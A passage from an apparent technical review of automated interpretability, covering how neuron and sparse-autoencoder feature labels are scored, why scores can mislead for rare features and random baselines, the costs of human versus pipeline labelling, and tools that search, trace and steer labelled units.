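In a comparison of existing labelling methods using CoSy, label quality varied substantially between methods, and labels for early layers were generally less accurate than labels for later ones. The human ratings in *Network Dissection* were also lowest in the first layer.

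A language model can write test texts in the same way. EleutherAI, the research group that maintains Delphi, warns that these texts can miss some of what activates a feature. If the label is "stop", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

### Four scores instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents four measures for features and neurons in language models. It argues that pipelines often optimise labels for one score, which can hide problems that another score would reveal.

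**Clarity** is a text version of CoSy. A language model generates texts that fit the label, and the pipeline compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. If $q$ is the share of generated–natural pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation, clarity is $|2q - 1|$. The score is 0 if the two sets of activations are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate completely. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that encodes a concept through unusually low activations can also score well.

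For **responsiveness**, the pipeline picks natural texts, some with the highest activations and some with lower ones. A language model rates the concept in each text as absent, partly present or clearly present, and the pipeline discards those rated partly present. It then applies the same formula as for clarity.

**Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether other concepts also produce high activations. The pipeline sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that contains the concept, it calculates what share of the texts so far contain it, then averages these shares. If only the first, second and fourth texts contain the concept, purity is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92$.

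**Faithfulness** is an intervention test. The pipeline multiplies the unit's activation by various factors while the model continues a random text, and a language model rates how often the concept appears. Let $R_0$ be the share of continuations containing the concept when the unit is off, and $R_{\max}$ the share at the best factor. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

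If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the unit off and 55% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

A label's scores, taken together, can indicate what is wrong with it. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt". Clarity was low because sentences written about belts did not reliably activate the feature. For another feature, low purity showed that the label described the feature's main meaning but missed its other meanings.

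Puri and colleagues also examined labels from an earlier project on Llama 3.1 8B. That project's explainer had been fine-tuned on labels with high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels had much higher responsiveness and purity than the earlier project's, but slightly lower clarity. The comparison somewhat favours their labels, since they had used FADE to improve the prompts that produced them.

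The methods differ in cost as well as in what they test:

| Score | What it tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the label predict the activation of each token? | A prediction for every token |
| Detection | Does the label separate activating texts from others? | One judgement per text |
| Fuzzing | Does the label identify the right tokens? | One judgement per text |
| Embedding score | Is the label similar to the activating texts? | Embeddings only |
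| CoSy | Do pictures of the label activate the neuron? | A set of new pictures for each label |
| Clarity | Do texts written from the label activate the unit? | A set of new texts for each label |
| Responsiveness and purity | Do high activations go with the concept, and only with it? | A rating for each natural text |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the activation put the concept into the output? | New continuations at every setting, and a rating for each |

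### Why a high score can still mean low precision

Suppose a detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. If a scorer uses the label to judge them, and accepts 90% of the activating texts and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, the detection score is 0.9, well above Delphi's median of 0.74.

Now suppose that the feature activates on one text in 1,000, and that somebody uses the label to search a million texts:

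| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,800 | 899,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 100,800 texts that the label picks out, only 900 activate the feature. That is a precision of 0.9%. On the balanced test, the same label had a precision of 90%. In general, if the label fits a share $r$ of activating texts and a share $f$ of the others, and a share $p$ of all texts activate the feature, then

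$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, even a small $f$ can make most of the selected texts false positives. For at least half of them to activate the feature, the label can wrongly accept no more than about 0.09% of inactive texts. A test with 50 inactive texts can't measure a rate that low. A label that wrongly accepts 2% of inactive texts has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right, but only about 4% of the texts it selects in the million-text search would activate the feature.

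Features this rare are not unusual. In the Gemma SAE described earlier, about 80 of 16,384 features are active at once, so the average feature is active on roughly one token in 200. The average feature is active in a larger share of texts, since each text has many tokens, but larger dictionaries tend to have rarer features. EleutherAI also says that its scores are biased towards recall, that random counterexamples provide little information about precision, and that the problem gets worse as features become more specific.

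The bias matters because explainers tend to write labels that are too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say that existing pipelines have this problem and also fail to account for features with several meanings. Random texts are a poor test of a broad label. Suppose a feature responds only to "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". A random text will almost never mention a belt of any kind, so the label will look precise.

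Ma and colleagues instead look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that these harder negative examples expose biases in existing methods. EleutherAI similarly suggests taking counterexamples from neighbouring features. Both approaches resemble Bouanani and colleagues' use of contrasting pictures, but they use the contrast to score labels rather than to write them.

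Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, go further and try to disprove a label. They study features that supposedly represent reasoning but may respond to superficial cues that often accompany it. To test this, they insert tokens into texts to see whether the tokens alone activate the feature, and use a language model to help find counterexamples.

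Adding harder examples is probably the best easy way to improve a detection test, but the resulting score is still not a precision, because it comes from a deliberately difficult set of texts that differs for each feature. To estimate precision in ordinary use, a pipeline would have to take natural texts that fit the label and count how many activate the feature. Measuring the activations takes little compute, but the scorer may have to read thousands of texts to find enough that fit a rare concept.

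### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deliberately damaging labels. For each neuron, they started with a good concept and a list of the inputs containing it. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged version a lower score than the original.

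They ran both tests on image and language models in eight settings, and also on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The results for real neurons include:

| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
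| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, predicting activation from the concept | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, predicting the concept from activation | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, inputs chosen at random | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (another combination of precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

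Many of the scores described above use metrics that failed. A detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups. CoSy uses MAD and the kind of AUC that predicts the concept from activation, so it can give high scores to labels that are too narrow. For example, pictures generated from the label "cat faces" would presumably strongly activate the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and the label would score well without mentioning cars. Bouanani and colleagues compared their labels with CLIP-Dissect's using a measure that has the same limitation, because it also relies on generated pictures.

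Oikarinen and colleagues consider this hard to avoid with generated inputs. The prompts specify what the generator should draw, but the pipeline hasn't checked which control pictures also fit the label, so it can't calculate recall properly.

Simulation uses a good metric, correlation, but fails because OpenAI's procedure takes half of its test texts from those with the highest activations. This makes the score behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains why a stricter assessment found high error rates among OpenAI's most confident labels.

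Because random changes to a list may seem an artificial way to damage a label, the researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They attribute most failures to concepts being rare. When a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, every metric except recall could detect the added labels. For rarer concepts, the difference in score shrank towards zero for the metrics that failed.

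A separate test used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to measure how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, but it dropped to 0.66 when half of the inputs came from the highest activations. IoU scored 0.81 and MAD 0.70. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing labels test, so a metric that fails that test can still be informative when the competing labels are mostly wrong.

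Pipelines include extra activating texts because random samples contain few examples for rare features. If a feature activates on one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts contains about one example. This makes it hard to fix the grades by choosing test inputs at random and using correlation.

### Scoring features that contain nothing learned

A label can describe a feature correctly even if the feature gives no information about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by labelling features from networks that had learned almost nothing.

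Pythia is a family of transformers, the standard design for language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers made several altered versions of each model. In one, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter and leave the model. A third was the model before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token was represented differently each time it appeared.

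They trained SAEs on the activations of every version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest model. Anthropic had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained model from a random one, but it tested only a single-layer model.

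The explanation seems to be that language itself has a lot of structure. Even a random network processes the word "papers" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on "papers". One feature from the untrained Pythia did this and was labelled accordingly. Such a label is accurate and deserves a good score, but it describes the input text more than anything the model has learned.

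Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. Features in the randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. Researchers hope to find features like these, but an average score over all features doesn't show whether any exist.

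Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which determines what direction the feature adds back to the layer's activations. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stayed at their random starting values
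- a frozen encoder, whose weights stayed random, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder
- a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

The pipeline scored 200 random features from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top examples, and a separate copy of the model used that label to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. The normal SAE had an average score of 0.90. The soft-frozen SAE had an average of 0.88 in the paper's detailed results, but 0.87 in its summary.

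Calling the soft-frozen SAE "random" overstates how restricted it is. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its encoder was also free to learn, and the encoder decides which texts activate a feature. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore a more relevant comparison for judging labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The label score fell sharply without a trained encoder but barely changed when the decoder was restricted.

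Korznikov and colleagues found similar results on tests that don't involve labels. A normal SAE scored 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without affecting others. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73. But across 30 comparisons with restricted SAEs, the normal SAE was significantly better 20 times on causal editing and 21 times on finding a single feature that matched a given concept. The label scores came from a single run, without a significance test.

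The choice of metric may be part of the problem in both studies. Heap and colleagues used AUC and Korznikov and colleagues used accuracy on a balanced test, and labels that are too broad are hard to detect with either metric. Some of the labels from randomised models were very broad. For example, one feature was most active on the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and "superlativeness", but the explainer described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Harder negative examples might separate trained from random models more clearly.

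### What the scores are still good for

Neither group concludes that SAEs are useless. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may contain features that random ones lack, and that their criticism concerns average scores. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Both groups recommend routinely running random baselines to show how much of a score comes from training.

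The scores can still be used to detect labels that are simply wrong, as CoSy's gap between 0.98 and 0.47 shows. They can also be used to compare two labels for the same unit, since the unit's rarity and the difficulty of the test texts are the same for both. For the "buffer" feature, the label that also mentioned "Buffy" had a much higher detection score, which is good evidence that the broader label was better. Such comparisons still need counterexamples that could show the broader label to be too broad.

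Small differences between averages deserve more caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of metrics for evaluating SAEs. He checked how much each metric's score changed when he reran it on the same SAE, whether the score tracked the truth on artificial data, and whether it could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed.

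### No answer key

In most current pipelines, a language model writes the label and a language model grades it. Sometimes the same model does both, as in the random-baseline experiments above. Feldhus and Kopf object that the scorer is itself opaque, so a high simulation score might reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

The process is only partly circular, because the activations are real measurements. A label can get a low score even when both models interpret it the same way, if the unit does something else. But what counts as fitting the label depends on the models, and a label could work well for a scorer but mean something different to a person. Training an explainer to get high scores may make this worse. The Llama labels that Puri and colleagues examined came from an explainer trained this way, and many had high simulation scores but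 low purity.

A stronger scorer helps, but judging which scorer is stronger requires a standard. Puri and colleagues compared cheaper scorers with GPT-4o, treating its ratings as correct. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as having no trace of the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing the concept, and 45% of the borderline ones. The 7% disagreement on texts without the concept is far larger than the 0.09% error rate that the rare feature in the earlier example would require. These texts may be harder than average, since the pipeline chose some of them for their high activations. Still, the scorer's mistakes could outnumber the texts that activate a rare feature.

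Researchers can check a scorer on neurons whose correct labels they know, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. But training assigns each of those neurons to a named class, and it doesn't do this for neurons in the middle of a network. Researchers can also build artificial data with known features. When Korznikov and colleagues did this with features of varying rarity, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A pipeline could label every feature in such an SAE perfectly and still miss most of the features in the data.

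Nobody has an independent list of what a hidden unit in a real model represents. If a unit's label scores 0.3, the label may be wrong, the scorer may have misapplied it, or the unit may respond to a mixture that no short phrase describes. The score alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, and most of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL had low scores.

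## How do automatic labels compare with human ones in cost and quality?

Hidden units have no known correct labels, so researchers often judge automatic labels against ones written by people. Cost is easier to compare than quality, although published figures for the cost of human labelling are rare.

### What people would cost

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid three interpretability researchers $70 an hour to try out software for checking labels. In one task, the researchers judged whether ready-made labels fitted a total of 129 features. They took 0.93, 0.75 and 0.79 minutes per feature, an average of 0.82.

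At that rate, judging the labels of an SAE with 16,384 features would take 224 hours and cost about $15,700. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 4,200 hours and cost about $294,000. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the software picked ambiguous features, which slow reviewers down, but also laid out the evidence for reviewers, which speeds them up.

Writing a label takes longer. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, reports that one author spent six hours labelling 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. That included writing about three drafts per neuron, which the author could score with software and improve. At 70 dollars an hour, each label costs 4.20 dollars. Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL at that rate would cost 1.29 million dollars and take one person almost nine years of 40-hour weeks.

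### What a pipeline costs

For image networks, the published savings are in computation. Oikarinen and Weng reported in 2022 that CLIP-Dissect was 10 to 200 times more efficient than earlier methods, and that it labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. The 200-fold figure comes from a comparison with Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection that searches for logical combinations of concepts. CLIP-Dissect also avoids the labour of outlining objects in pictures, which is not included in these figures.

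OpenAI gave no price for labelling language-model neurons in 2023. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for prior methods.

Those totals seem to leave out most of the scoring. EleutherAI's prices for Claude were 3,400 dollars per million features for writing labels and 2,540 dollars for scoring them on five texts each. For 1.5 million features, this comes to 8,910 dollars, close to the advertised 8,500. But EleutherAI's detection test used 70 texts per feature, which is 14 batches of five. Scoring all 70 would cost about 35,600 dollars per million features, roughly ten times as much as writing the labels. The total for 1.5 million features would then be about 58,000 dollars, still much cheaper than the earlier methods.

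The later Delphi paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gives prices for scoring on 100 texts per feature. These are its figures for Llama 3.1 70B, scaled to a million features (the embedding score uses a much smaller model):

| Step | Dollars per million features |
|---|---|
| Writing the label | 200 |
| Embedding score | 500 |
| Detection | 5,880 |
| Fuzzing | 6,760 |
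| Simulation, all tokens at once | 36,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 187,000 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind the best closed models don't provide.

The $200 figure for writing the labels looks too low. The scoring prices work out at about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that rate $200 buys fewer than 600 tokens per feature. Delphi's 40 excerpts of 32 tokens alone come to 1,280. Even if writing a label costs four or five times the stated amount, scoring it by detection costs several times more than writing it. Repeated instructions make up about 70% of the detection tokens, so storing them for reuse could narrow the gap.

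Transluce, by contrast, spent more on writing labels than on scoring them. It labelled all 458,752 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, paying $15,951 for writing and $5,174 for scoring, or $0.046 per neuron in total. Each neuron received two labels, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. For example, one neuron had strongly negative activations on text about the west coast of the United States and strongly positive ones on text about the east coast.

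Writing the labels was expensive because the pipeline generated 25 candidates for each direction and kept the best. The candidates' scores can differ widely. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a label describing roughly that pattern scored 0.86, while another describing terms from technical or official documents scored 0.01.

Choi and colleagues reduced the cost of this approach in two ways:

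- **A cheaper scorer.** They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a label and a text. It needed no worked examples and could use a much shorter prompt than OpenAI's method.
- **A better explainer.** GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidates for each direction of 2,000 neurons. The researchers then trained it to produce the highest-scoring candidate straight away. Without that training, GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the trained version achieved in 50.

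They later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the resulting labels, and it scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini.

Neither project gives a price for collecting activations, so these figures are rough estimates. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a 9-billion-parameter model on the 10 million tokens that Delphi uses therefore takes $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need half an hour, which costs about a dollar at the 1.79 dollars per hour that Transluce paid. Transluce's collection included 10 billion tokens of web text, which would cost about 800 dollars on the same assumptions. One pass through the texts supplies activations for every unit, so this cost hardly depends on how many units need labels. It is the smallest of the three costs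 in both projects.

Applied to the same two jobs, the rates compare as follows:

| Method | 16,384 features (dollars) | 307,200 neurons (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes the labels, 3.6 minutes each | 68,800 | 1,290,000 |
| Person judges ready-made labels, 0.82 minutes each | 15,700 | 294,000 |
| Transluce's pipeline, 2024 prices | 750 | 14,100 |
| Delphi with Llama and detection scoring, published 2025 | 100 | 1,870 |

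Transluce's price covers two labels per neuron, so each label cost about 2.3 cents, roughly 1/180 of the $4.20 for a human label. The machine rows leave out the time researchers spent building the pipelines, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

### Are the labels as good as a person's?

People wrote better labels than the early automatic pipelines did. In Bau and colleagues' 2017 test, raters accepted more of the human-written labels than of the automatic ones. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI hired contractors to write and evaluate labels for comparison with GPT-4's, and concluded that GPT-4's were worse.

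Bau and colleagues had asked people whether a label fitted, while OpenAI later relied mostly on simulation scores. Atkinson and Feucht note that people tended to prefer the labels that scored well, but that the scoring model was still worse than people at predicting activations.

In July 2024, EleutherAI reported that labels from language models were similar to human ones. The human labels came from Gonçalo Paulo, one of the researchers, who labelled only 35 features, while the models labelled 350. In the later Delphi paper, the middle half of the detection scores for human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. With that much spread, an average over 35 features has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, which is larger than the gap between the scores of the large and small Llama models in the same paper.

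The Delphi paper increased the human sample to 100 features. These are the median scores:

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The larger models tied with the person on detection and fuzzing, so a scorer could pick out the right texts and tokens about equally well with either kind of label. The person was clearly ahead on simulation, where the scorer has to predict the strength of the activation on every token, so the human labels may have been more exact about where a feature is active. EleutherAI also cautions that people don't always write labels to get high fuzzing and detection scores, and that labels people find good might need a different measure.

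To test how far these scores reflect human opinion, the same researchers had people rate 81 labels against 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). They then ranked the labels by human rating and by each score. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding score. A tie on detection is therefore some evidence that people would find two sets of labels equally good, but people might still prefer one set.

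Transluce's result is the most favourable to automation. Four experts each labelled some neurons. The one who consistently scored highest, an author of the study, then labelled 100 random neurons using the same top examples that the explainer received. On new texts, the automatic labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human labels. The automatic label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

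The comparison was not quite even, because the pipeline could choose from 25 candidates per neuron, whereas the person wrote about three. The scorer was also trained on labels from a similar explainer, so it may have favoured that style. To check this, Choi and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 70B model as the scorer. The automatic labels still scored higher, but only by 0.38 to 0.34, for 65 neurons. Both scorers used mostly texts with very high activations, which makes it hard to detect labels that are too broad.

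A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a noticeably better label. For one neuron, the automatic label was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three examples, and it scored 0.83. The human label was "Terms related to reinforcement learning", with seven examples, and it scored 0.74. A user would learn much the same from either. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer can pick up patterns between labels and activations that people can't interpret, and so give higher scores to labels that are less clear to a human reader.

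Atkinson and Feucht describe two further comparisons. The better one used human judges and tested MAIA, an AI agent that labels image neurons by generating and editing pictures to check its guesses. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons with known correct labels and gave human labellers the same tools as the agent. The judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels. The other comparison tested SASC, which used GPT-3 to label features of BERT, an older language model. SASC's labels scored higher than human labels on SASC's own measure. Like CoSy, that measure is based on inputs generated from the label, so it can favour labels that are too narrow.

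These results suggest that by 2024 a good pipeline could name what a set of examples has in common about as well as a researcher who spends a few minutes on it. They don't show that such a pipeline could replace a thorough investigation, because the human labellers in these comparisons spent far less time than Olah and colleagues spent on their curve detectors.

### Paying a crowd to judge labels

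Zhou and colleagues paid crowd workers to write labels. Crowd workers can also grade them, which avoids having one model judge another's work. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) planned such a study on a budget of about 2.20 dollars per neuron-label pair, enough for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. That is more than twice the 0.96 dollars that an expert's 0.82 minutes would cost, but the experts looked at only 20 texts per feature, all of which activated it.

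Crowd ratings are noisy even with 180 inputs. Oikarinen expected an error of around 25% in the correlation between the ratings and the neuron's activations. Starting from the predictions of SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, matches pictures with text, reduced the expected error to around 20%, but it also made the evaluation depend partly on a model again.

Grading 16,384 labels with crowd ratings would cost about $36,000. Comparing five labelling methods on 100 neurons would cost $1,100, so crowd ratings are affordable for choosing a pipeline but not for checking every label it produces.

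### The costs that remain

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular label is right still has to check it. At the experts' rate, checking every label in a 16,384-feature SAE would cost about 150 times as much as producing and scoring the labels with Delphi, and that rate covers only a quick judgement of each label. A more careful reference set of 233 features took one author in Kim and colleagues' team about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, even with an AI model suggesting answers.

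Checking a random sample is much cheaper. At the experts' rate, checking 400 labels takes 5.5 hours and costs about 380 dollars. Assuming the checkers are right, this gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels to within five percentage points, which is worth the cost for a team about to rely on an SAE's labels. It doesn't show which of the other 15,984 labels are wrong, so the team still has to check any label that an important decision depends on.

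The cost of acting on a wrong label is harder to estimate because it depends on the task. Suppose labelling an SAE costs 100 dollars and a researcher follows up 20 of the labels. If six are wrong and each takes two hours to expose, she loses 12 hours, worth 840 dollars at the same wage. If a wrong label instead hides the feature she is searching for, she may never discover the error.

When EleutherAI asked a model to write sentences from 300 automatic labels, a significant fraction of the labels failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. Transluce's users found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and early trials of its model-steering tool showed that labels also need to be accurate about related texts that don't activate the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported weak causal results, so a user who relied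 on even one of GPT-4's most confident labels to change the model's behaviour would probably have wasted the effort.

Labelling errors may also be concentrated in the neurons where they do the most harm. OpenAI found that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 did not explain many of the interesting ones well.

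## What can an analysis tool do once every neuron has a label?

### Searching by meaning

Once features have labels, a user can type "medical advice" into a tool such as Neuronpedia and get a list of features with similar labels. Because the search relies entirely on labels, a feature that responds to drug doses but is labelled "numbers followed by units" won't appear, and a feature wrongly given a medical label will look the same as the correct results.

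A tool can also search the evidence behind the labels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, present a tool for image networks that does this. For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens crops the top examples to the parts that matter, converts them into embeddings with a model like CLIP, and averages the embeddings into a single one, $\vartheta_k$. About 30 examples were enough for the average to settle. The user's query becomes an embedding $q$ in the same way, and the tool looks for the neuron with the highest value of

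$$s(q, \vartheta_k) - s(q_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $q_0$ is the embedding of an empty text. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that a neuron would have to any text at all. The query can also be a picture.

Dreyer and colleagues searched the neurons of a version of ResNet-50 by concept. The two best matches for "person" were a neuron that responds to hijabs and one that responds to dark skin. The second also contributed to the class "steel drum", which could point to a fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs. Researchers had found such neurons before, but largely by chance.

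A search that finds no matching neuron is harder to interpret than one that finds a match. No neuron in the network matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and Dreyer and colleagues treat this as a gap in what the network has learned. But the network may represent a breed with several neurons, or the embedding model may be bad at telling breeds apart.

### Finding the units behind one answer

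People who debug a model often start from a wrong answer and want to know which neurons produced it. Transluce built its neuron labels for this purpose and uses them in Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B influenced an answer. An AI assistant inside the tool, the "linter", relies on the labels to cluster the neurons relevant to the user's question by subject. The user can then strengthen or suppress a whole cluster.

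Choi and colleagues report that users of the tool found previously unknown spurious correlations behind known failures of the model. They also report that the linter sometimes misses informative clusters. Transluce's labels cover only the activations in a neuron's top examples, but a neuron can strongly influence an answer at a far lower activation.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2024, explains how a similar tool chose which features to show. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its demo combined a chat window with an SAE for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For the token that the model actually chose, the tool calculates

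$$L = \pi_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{\pi}$$

where $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is that token's logit and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average logit of all tokens. It then estimates how much $L$ would change if each feature's activation changed slightly, adds up these effects over all positions in the text, and lists the features with the largest totals.

Subtracting the average logit matters because a feature can raise the chosen token's logit without making that token more likely. Suppose that a small increase in feature A raises the chosen token's logit by 2 and leaves the average unchanged, while the same increase in feature B raises every logit by 2. A's effect on $L$ is 2 and B's is 0, which reflects the fact that only A makes the chosen token more likely.

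The user can then change a listed feature. The SAE never rebuilds the layer's activations perfectly, so the software keeps the missing part, $\epsilon$, and adds it back:

$$\tilde{x} = f_{\text{dec}}(\tilde{h}) + \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the list of feature activations after the user's change, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the SAE's decoder, and $\tilde{x}$ is what the rest of the model receives. This means the SAE's errors don't alter the answer.

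Goodfire's labels were often least helpful for the features with the most influence. Many of these features activate on punctuation or on special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. The explainer, Claude, tended to label them as if they were about those tokens, when they store information about the surrounding text.

The labels also didn't show which features were worth changing. Some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspects the ineffective ones belong to concepts spread over several layers, of which the SAE covers only one. Goodfire also found "echo" features, which respond to similar inputs. Strengthening one was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several. So a user who switches off one labelled feature and sees no change can't conclude that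 the concept played no part in the answer. Goodfire had deprecated the demo by February 2026.

### Reading a traced circuit

Researchers trace circuits to see how influential units work together, which a list of those units doesn't show. A circuit is a set of connected units that contribute to a particular output. When the units have labels, a person can read the circuit as a diagram.

Dreyer and colleagues drew a graph for the class "ox" in their ResNet. Neurons with the same label form one node, and the connections show how much each node contributes to later ones. One node had the label "wheel", which makes sense because some photographs show ox carts, but a wheel is poor evidence that an image shows an ox. Another had the label "long fur" and received input from a "grass" node in the layer below. The researchers concluded that this neuron responds to long-furred animals on green grass,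 so the connection made the label more exact.

The same example also shows how a diagram can hide a problem. The paper lists the "long fur" neuron as number 179 in the network's third block of layers. It later gives the same number and block for a neuron that matched none of the prepared labels, which the researchers associated with Indian people after looking at its examples. One of the numbers may be a mistake, or the neuron may be polysemantic. Somebody who reads only the node names would notice neither possibility.

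Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use circuits in language models to write better labels. Their features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the calculation a layer performs. This makes it easy to trace how an earlier feature $i$ affects a later feature $j$. In the simplest case, its contribution is

$$a_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor, $a_i$, is the earlier feature's activation on the current token. The second compares the direction $d_i$ that the earlier feature writes with the direction $e_j$ that the later feature reads. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

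WeightLens uses the strength of a feature's connections to label it without an explainer. It finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature, then keeps only the tokens that activate the feature when tested. This produced validated labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context, and ordinary labels for them were also poor.

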